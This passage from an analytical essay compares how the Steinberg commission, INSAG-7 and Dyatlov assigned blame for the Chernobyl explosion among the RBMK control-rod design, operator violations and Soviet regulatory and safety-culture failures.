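| Minimum power for steady running | No limit | 700 MW |
| Reactivity added if all the water turns to steam | About 5β | 0.1–1.0β at 15 reactors near full power, 1994–1995 |

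Engineers also replaced the rods with ones that left no column of water at the bottom of the channel. The new fast rods alone could lower reactivity by more than 2β.

The commission's stronger argument was that engineers had proposed several of these changes years earlier, including longer absorbers and a separate fast shutdown system. In 1977 NIKIET suggested that a scram should also drive the short rods into the core from below, which would have offset the rise in reactivity at the bottom of the core. Most RBMKs, including Unit 4, still lacked this change when the accident happened.

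The repairs were still incomplete ten years after the accident. GRS thought a repeat of the explosion hardly possible, but noted that RBMKs still had no second, independent shutdown system. Keeping the ORM above its minimum still depended on operating rules. The Soviet side had promised an automatic shutdown for a low ORM in 1986, but it was still only in preparation at two Leningrad units.

### Whether the rods caused the explosion

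The commission concluded that the power surge began when the engineer pressed the scram button. It relied partly on a 1986 analysis by the Kurchatov Institute, which compared 13 possible explanations with data from Unit 4's diagnostic program. Only the effect of the displacers was consistent with the data. The rejected explanations included sabotage, hydrogen explosions, burst pipes, a faulty automatic controller, a serious error in moving the rods, and pumps failing as water boiled inside them.

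It is unclear when the institute reached this result. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the institute had reviewed the 13 explanations in May and June 1986, before its deputy director Legasov spoke in Vienna. According to Annex I, the institute approved its written report only after the Vienna presentation.

Ruling out 12 explanations does not rule out a combination of them, or one that nobody listed. But Soviet and American calculations also counted against the 1986 account. They found that the slowing pumps had added so little reactivity that a small movement of the rods could have cancelled it. In 1990 NIKIET too concluded that the test did not account for the explosion.

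NIKIET nevertheless denied that the rods alone could have destroyed the reactor. Its calculations, like others, showed that the scram shifted power to the bottom of the core, but the local peaks it calculated were too low to damage the fuel. It looked for an additional disturbance, such as failing pumps, boiling at the core inlet, a leak in the pipes below the core, or a brief opening of the steam safety valves.

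The commission replied that the result depended heavily on the reactor's exact state before the scram. It preferred a model from the Ministry of Power's research institute, which used data recorded 70 seconds before the button was pressed. Varying the initial power distribution by up to 20 per cent gave a total power after 6.5 seconds of either 31 or 64 times its starting level, and either 5 or 40 fuel assemblies became hot enough to break up. The commission thought damage to three or four could destroy the reactor, because the space around the graphite could not release the steam from more than two burst channels. It added that in four years nobody had published quantitative proof of an additional disturbance.

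This reply shows only that the rods could have been enough. If small changes in the starting data determine whether the fuel survives, a calculation that ends in an explosion needs independent support as much as one that does not.

The calculations in Annex II differ widely. NIKIET's model gave a surge of 3.5 times the initial power, the Kurchatov Institute's about 80 times, and a third model about 9 times. None reproduced the alarms recorded three seconds after the button was pressed, although the commission had judged its preferred model consistent with them.

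Steinberg has said that Annex II does not differ in principle from his commission's report. Both name the rods and the effect of steam as main factors. But Annex II gives equal weight to the unauthorised state the reactor had been brought into, and it does not say that the rods started the surge.

GRS held instead that power had begun to run away slowly during the test, before the scram made this worse. In its calculation, the falling flow of water could cause a runaway even with an ORM of 30, though later and with a lower peak, so keeping to the ORM limit would not have made the reactor safe. But GRS assumed that the flow fell by 0.8 per cent a second, roughly two to three times the rate the commission reported (10 to 15 per cent over 35 seconds). The calculation is therefore better evidence that the design was dangerous than of what happened in the last seconds before the scram.

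The commission was also inconsistent about the crew's part in the accident. Its opening summary says that the accident was "initiated by erroneous actions on the part of the operating personnel" and that the design made the consequences disproportionate. But its analysis says the initiating event was pressing the scram button, which is not in itself an error, and its conclusions say that the designers' choices caused the disaster. The statements can be reconciled if the "erroneous actions" were the earlier ones that left the reactor at low power with too many rods withdrawn. The commission did say that withdrawing those rods had created the conditions for a much larger surge, and that it did not condone the crew's violations.

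## INSAG-7: what it changed and what it kept

INSAG-7, published in November 1992, names three major factors in the accident: the physics of the reactor, the design of its control rods, and the state the crew had put the reactor in. No procedure described that state, and no independent body had studied it. INSAG accepted most of the Steinberg commission's case, but the two bodies did not agree on every charge against the operators.

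### The charges of 1986

The commission compared the charges with the station's written procedures. INSAG then gave its own ruling on each, relying largely on the commission's evidence.

| Charge in 1986 | Steinberg commission's finding | INSAG's ruling in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 MW | No document forbade it, so the staff were not to blame, though they departed from the test programme | No ban existed, though there should have been one |
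| Letting the ORM fall too low | A breach | A breach, and more dangerous than INSAG had thought in 1986 |
| Running all eight main pumps | Permitted, but the flow through some pumps exceeded the limit | The same |
| Disconnecting the ECCS | A breach, with no effect on the accident | Permitted with the chief engineer's approval; no effect on the accident, but a sign of poor safety culture |
| Disabling the steam-drum protection | Steam pressure: a permitted change. Water level: a breach, but a second level of protection still worked | Staff never disabled it; at most a technical breach over the water level |
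| Blocking the two-turbine shutdown signal | The procedures allowed it at such low power | The procedures required it, and the signal might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Letting power fall to 30 MW | Cause unknown | Apparently no operator error as such |

The low ORM is the only breach of a written rule that both bodies linked to the explosion, and even here INSAG-1 was wrong about the rule. It gave the limit as 30 rods, which became the shutdown limit only after the accident; the limit that night was 15. Unit 4 began its power reduction with an ORM of 31, so a limit of 30 would have put the crew in breach for most of the following day. The designers were not consistent about the limit either, since a safety report for the station's third stage, which both institutes approved in 1983, prohibited operation only below 10.

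The staff may have breached the real limit of 15 twice. The commission found that the ORM was at or below 15 from about 07:00 to 13:30 on 25 April, and assumed that the staff had knowingly carried on. But the computer had left out the twelve automatic rods. Dyatlov, who had directed the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International in November 1991 that these rods brought the total to at least 15. Chornobyl NPP's own history, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, puts the ORM slightly below the limit and adds that the chief engineer allowed the reactor to keep running. If so, he exceeded his authority, which covered only margins above 15.

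The second breach came in the last part of the night. Dyatlov conceded that the staff had overlooked it, though it would have been hard to detect. According to Chornobyl NPP, an operator estimating the ORM from the xenon curves in the reactor manual would have got 15 or 16 rods at 01:00, just inside the limit. The calculation from the computer tape gave about 8 rods for 01:22.

The commission and INSAG applied different rules to the ECCS. The commission found a breach because the operating procedures required the system to be ready once staff had heated the cooling circuit above 100 °C after a maintenance shutdown. INSAG considered the chief engineer's approval of the disconnection for the test sufficient, because a separate set of procedures let him switch off the system's automatic start. However, the ECCS was off for more than eleven hours, and one passage of INSAG-7 suggests that so long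 a disconnection was a violation after all. Chornobyl NPP agrees that staff should have reconnected the system when the controller postponed the test.

INSAG was more lenient than the commission about the fall to 30 MW. It cited the commission's finding that the cause was unknown, and a private communication in which Dyatlov said that the control system had not worked properly. Elsewhere, the commission had written that the engineer at the controls failed to correct an imbalance in the automatic regulator quickly enough. Chornobyl NPP still calls the fall an operator's mistake.

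Neither body settled whether the crew was allowed to raise the power again after it fell. The procedures permitted this after a partial reduction, but after a shutdown they required an ORM of 30, and Dyatlov estimated that it was 24 at midnight. The procedures defined a shutdown as a reduction to zero power, but did not specify whether this meant the neutron reading, which dropped to zero, or the heat output, which did not. Dyatlov considered the distinction irrelevant because Unit 4 had no instrument that measured heat output directly.

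The Steinberg commission thought the fall in power and its recovery were largely to blame for the consequences, but said it could not decide whether the crew had acted correctly. It also estimated, subject to further study, that any scram from 00:30 onwards would have damaged the core. If so, the crew had only a few minutes after the power collapsed to shut down safely by the normal method.

### What INSAG still held against the crew

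INSAG wrote that it did not retract INSAG-1 and that the earlier conclusions stood except where INSAG-7 clearly changed them. The IAEA describes the result as a shift of emphasis from the operating staff to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. Two of the nine broader problems listed at the end of INSAG-7 are specifically about the operators: they did not understand the safety of their plant well enough, and they had too little respect for formal procedures. INSAG still considered some of their critical actions "most ill judged".

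INSAG-7 criticised the crew most harshly for changing the test on the spot. When they could not reach 700 MW, they went ahead at 200 MW without stopping to think, although they knew that the plant was in a very different condition from the one planned. INSAG did not accept the defence that no rule forbade 200 MW. In its view, staff who find that a test cannot go as planned should stop until someone has properly evaluated the changes. The decision to continue led to the rod positions, the uneven distribution of power and the water temperature at 01:23.

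INSAG's other main criticism was that the crew had put the rods where they would have weakened any scram, even if well designed. Few neutrons reach the edge of a core, so an absorber that starts there does little until it has moved some way into the core. INSAG thought avoiding this should be second nature to responsible operators and to the people who write their instructions.

The criticism applies more to the instructions than to the crew. The Steinberg commission pointed out that operators of other reactors, including the WWER, the Soviet pressurised-water type, were allowed to withdraw control rods completely. INSAG wrote that the Unit 4 staff apparently thought any arrangement of rods was safe as long as the ORM was at least 15, and nothing in their procedures contradicted this.

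### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov left prison in October 1990 on health grounds and answered INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International in September 1995. He had an obvious interest in the report's conclusions, but he was also a witness, and some of his objections can be checked against the report's annexes.

He wrote that he had chosen the figure of 700 MW himself, for a reason unrelated to safety. He had expected to check the main safety valves shortly before the turbine test. Each valve could pass 725 tonnes of steam an hour, so checking them required a good deal of power, although the test itself did not. After the power collapsed, he decided to stop at 200 MW because that was enough, and he rejected the claim that the reactor could not go higher.

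This shows that 700 MW was never a safety limit, but it also supports INSAG's complaint. The man who wrote the plan changed it in the middle of the night, on his own judgement and without review. He chose a level at which the RBMK was especially dangerous. He had not been told this in any document, which is a reason to have people who know more about the reactor review such decisions.

Dyatlov had a stronger objection about the cooling water. INSAG wrote that water entered the core so close to boiling that steam began to form at or near the bottom. Dyatlov had disputed this since 1987, when he wrote to the head of the IAEA. He argued that faster pumping brings the water at the inlet closer to the temperature in the steam drums, but also raises the pressure at the inlet, and water under higher pressure boils at a higher temperature. He said that at 200 MW boiling began only at the very top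 of the core, and that the regulations allowed the reactor to run with little or no margin below boiling.

Annex I supports him on the location, since the Steinberg commission also found steam only in the upper part of the core. But the commission added that a small rise in power would have produced much more new steam in the lower part than in the upper. So INSAG seems to have been wrong about where the water was boiling but right that the core was unusually sensitive. The commission attributed this sensitivity mainly to the low power and only partly to the extra pumps.

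Dyatlov also rejected INSAG's claim that the low ORM had made the effect of steam so dangerous. Using figures from a 1993 article by N. Laletin, he calculated in Nuclear Engineering International that the fall from 15 rods to 8 added 0.14 percentage points of reactivity to a steam effect of 2.5 to 3 per cent, an increase of about a twentieth. Annex I again supports him, since it reports that the effect of steam approached +5β even at the authorised ORM of 26 to 30 rods. But this answers only half of INSAG's case, because the missing rods had a much larger effect on the scram.

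Dyatlov's weakest objection is that INSAG blamed the staff for pressing the scram button. INSAG called the scram a probable decisive factor but attributed its effect to the rods' faulty design. More usefully, Dyatlov wrote that the crew had agreed beforehand to shut the reactor down as part of the test, that the control room was quiet, and that the shift foreman gave the order without any sign of alarm. Steinberg, whose commission had been unable to explain the order, later told Nuclear Engineering International that the operator pressed the button because the test was complete.

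In 1991 Dyatlov called the design the "sole reason" for the accident. He argued that in a reactor built to the regulations, the crew's mistake over the ORM would have led at worst to an unplanned shutdown. That is a good argument about who was responsible for the scale of the disaster, but it does not excuse the way he changed the test, which would have been poor practice at any reactor.

### Whether it matters which flaw struck last

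INSAG declined to rule on what had finally set off the surge. It thought that other weaknesses in the RBMK could have caused "this or an almost identical accident", for example through a failed pump or a burst fuel channel. It concluded that it did not matter which one had been the actual cause, only that the defect in the rods existed and could have destroyed the reactor.

This is sound for repairing reactors. An engineer who finds several ways in which a reactor could explode should remove all of them, whichever came first on 26 April, and the Soviet repairs addressed several. A fortieth-anniversary overview in Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that RBMKs were still running at Smolensk, Kursk and Leningrad after further changes, including fuel containing erbium and more neutron sensors in the core.

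Even for repairs, the argument holds only if the list of flaws is complete. If NIKIET was right that the rods alone could not have destroyed the reactor, engineers needed to know what else had happened so they could prevent it. Dyatlov also disputed one item on INSAG's list. He argued that a burst in one or two channels would let more water into the core and cool the graphite, and that both effects would lower reactivity.

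The argument is a much weaker basis for judging people. If the rods started the surge, the engineer who pressed the button was following the normal shutdown procedure, and cancelling the test at the last minute would have made no difference, because he would have pressed the same button. Dyatlov thought the reactor would then have exploded 36 seconds earlier. If steam started the surge as the pumps slowed, the test was the trigger, and the decision to run it at 200 MW is much more to blame.

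People can also deserve blame for taking a risk, whether or not it leads to harm. So INSAG could condemn those who left a known defect in the rods without proving that the defect was the final cause of the accident. But this kind of blame depends on what each person knew, and the designers knew that a scram could add reactivity, while the crew did not. This makes the emphasis in INSAG-7's conclusions hard to justify. They call only the crew's changes to the test reprehensible, although the body of the report uses the same word for the long failure to correct the defect.

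### The organisations behind the reactor

INSAG-1 had said little about how the Soviet Union regulated nuclear power. INSAG-7 concluded that Unit 4 and the other RBMKs should have had far more independent safety review, which would "surely" have exposed the defects in the design. This is probably too optimistic, because Soviet specialists had already found the main defects, after the Leningrad accident of 1975 and in the start-up tests of 1983. The Soviet Union lacked a body with the independence and power to make the designers act on such findings.

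Until 1984 the Soviet nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry as the reactor's designers. The Steinberg commission did not consider it independent even afterwards, because it remained part of the state authorities that built nuclear stations and generated electricity. In 1991 the commission wrote that the regulatory bodies still had no legal basis and lacked money and staff. The commission worked for the regulator and had reason to want it strengthened, but INSAG also concluded that the regulatory regime had been ineffective in analysing safety, setting requirements for training and enforcing its own rules.

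No single organisation was responsible for the overall safety of a station either. The Soviet Union had no law on nuclear power. Ministries made the main decisions, and the stations could decide little without approval from the designers and the regulator. According to the commission, the designers bore no responsibility for the decisions they controlled.

The Soviet leadership had heard much of this in 1986, but the public learned only about the blame placed on the station's managers. According to Chornobyl NPP, the government commission that investigated the accident blamed both ministries and the regulator as well as the managers, and criticised the regulator for acting indecisively.

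Poor communication of lessons from Soviet stations and from abroad made the other failures worse. In the foreword to INSAG-7, the head of the IAEA wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, such as the need for better training and systematic study of operating experience. Secrecy was one reason. The organisations that developed the RBMK also worked on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet authorities classified technical information about Three Mile Island, according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*, an article for the fortieth anniversary.

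The operating side also missed warnings. Dyatlov recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that operators had sometimes seen alarms for high or fast-rising power just after a scram. They dismissed the alarms as false because they could not explain them. Volkov, the Kurchatov Institute specialist who blamed the design within days of the accident, criticised the Ministry of Power for taking too little notice of these alarms. If Dyatlov's interpretation is right, the alarms were signs of real power surges that the rods had caused before the accident.

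INSAG also found that the regulator had been too weak to counter pressure for production. The Steinberg commission described how bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to put output before safety, and it saw the same priority in the reactor's design. According to the documents for the RBMK's protection system, rapid shutdown was not to be the usual response to an emergency signal, because each station supplied so much of the local grid's power. In most emergencies, the system was to lower the power in a controlled way and keep the reactor running.

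In 1986 the Soviet delegation listed the crew's handling of the protection for water level in the steam drums as a violation, and this charge has a similar origin. The protection had two settings, and staff had to switch between them as the reactor's power changed. The designers gave the operator a key for this because automatic switching could have shut the reactor down completely during emergency fluctuations in the water level.

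### Safety culture beyond the control room

INSAG extended the idea of safety culture beyond the plant's staff in *Safety Culture* (INSAG-4, 1991). It traced safety culture to national law, which establishes who is responsible for safety, and made managers responsible for instilling that culture through their own attitudes and practices.

INSAG applied this wider meaning to Chernobyl in 1992. It concluded that the accident resulted from a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear power stations. The deficiency was at least as great in design, engineering, construction, manufacture and regulation as in operation. The Steinberg commission used the idea in the same way, and argued that the designers' repeated assurances about the RBMK had made its operators complacent.

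The wider term, "safety culture", spreads responsibility more fairly, but it is also vague. Although INSAG withdrew its claim that disconnecting the ECCS was forbidden and agreed that the disconnection had not affected the accident, it still cited it as evidence of poor safety culture. That criticism is reasonable, because the system was off for hours longer than the test required. But a charge of poor safety culture depends much more on the judgement of whoever makes it than does a charge of breaking a rule, which can be checked against the rule, as the commission did.

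Several publications for the fortieth anniversary took up INSAG's institutional findings without re-examining the individual charges. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributed the accident to technical overconfidence, poor sharing of information and a system in which contrary views went unheard. The overview in Nuclear Engineering International called the design flaws the primary cause and said that the operators had pushed the plant into an unstable state, which is close to INSAG's position in 1992.

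An adviser to the Dutch nuclear regulator, quoted in ANVS's *40 years after chernobyl lessons for nuclear safety* (2026), called the failure of safety culture one of INSAG's most important conclusions. He thought the crew's response seemed logical but had the opposite effect to the one they intended, because they did not understand the reactor well enough. The article also claims that the staff wanted to stop the test and that management insisted on continuing. INSAG did not find this, and Dyatlov's two articles do not mention it.
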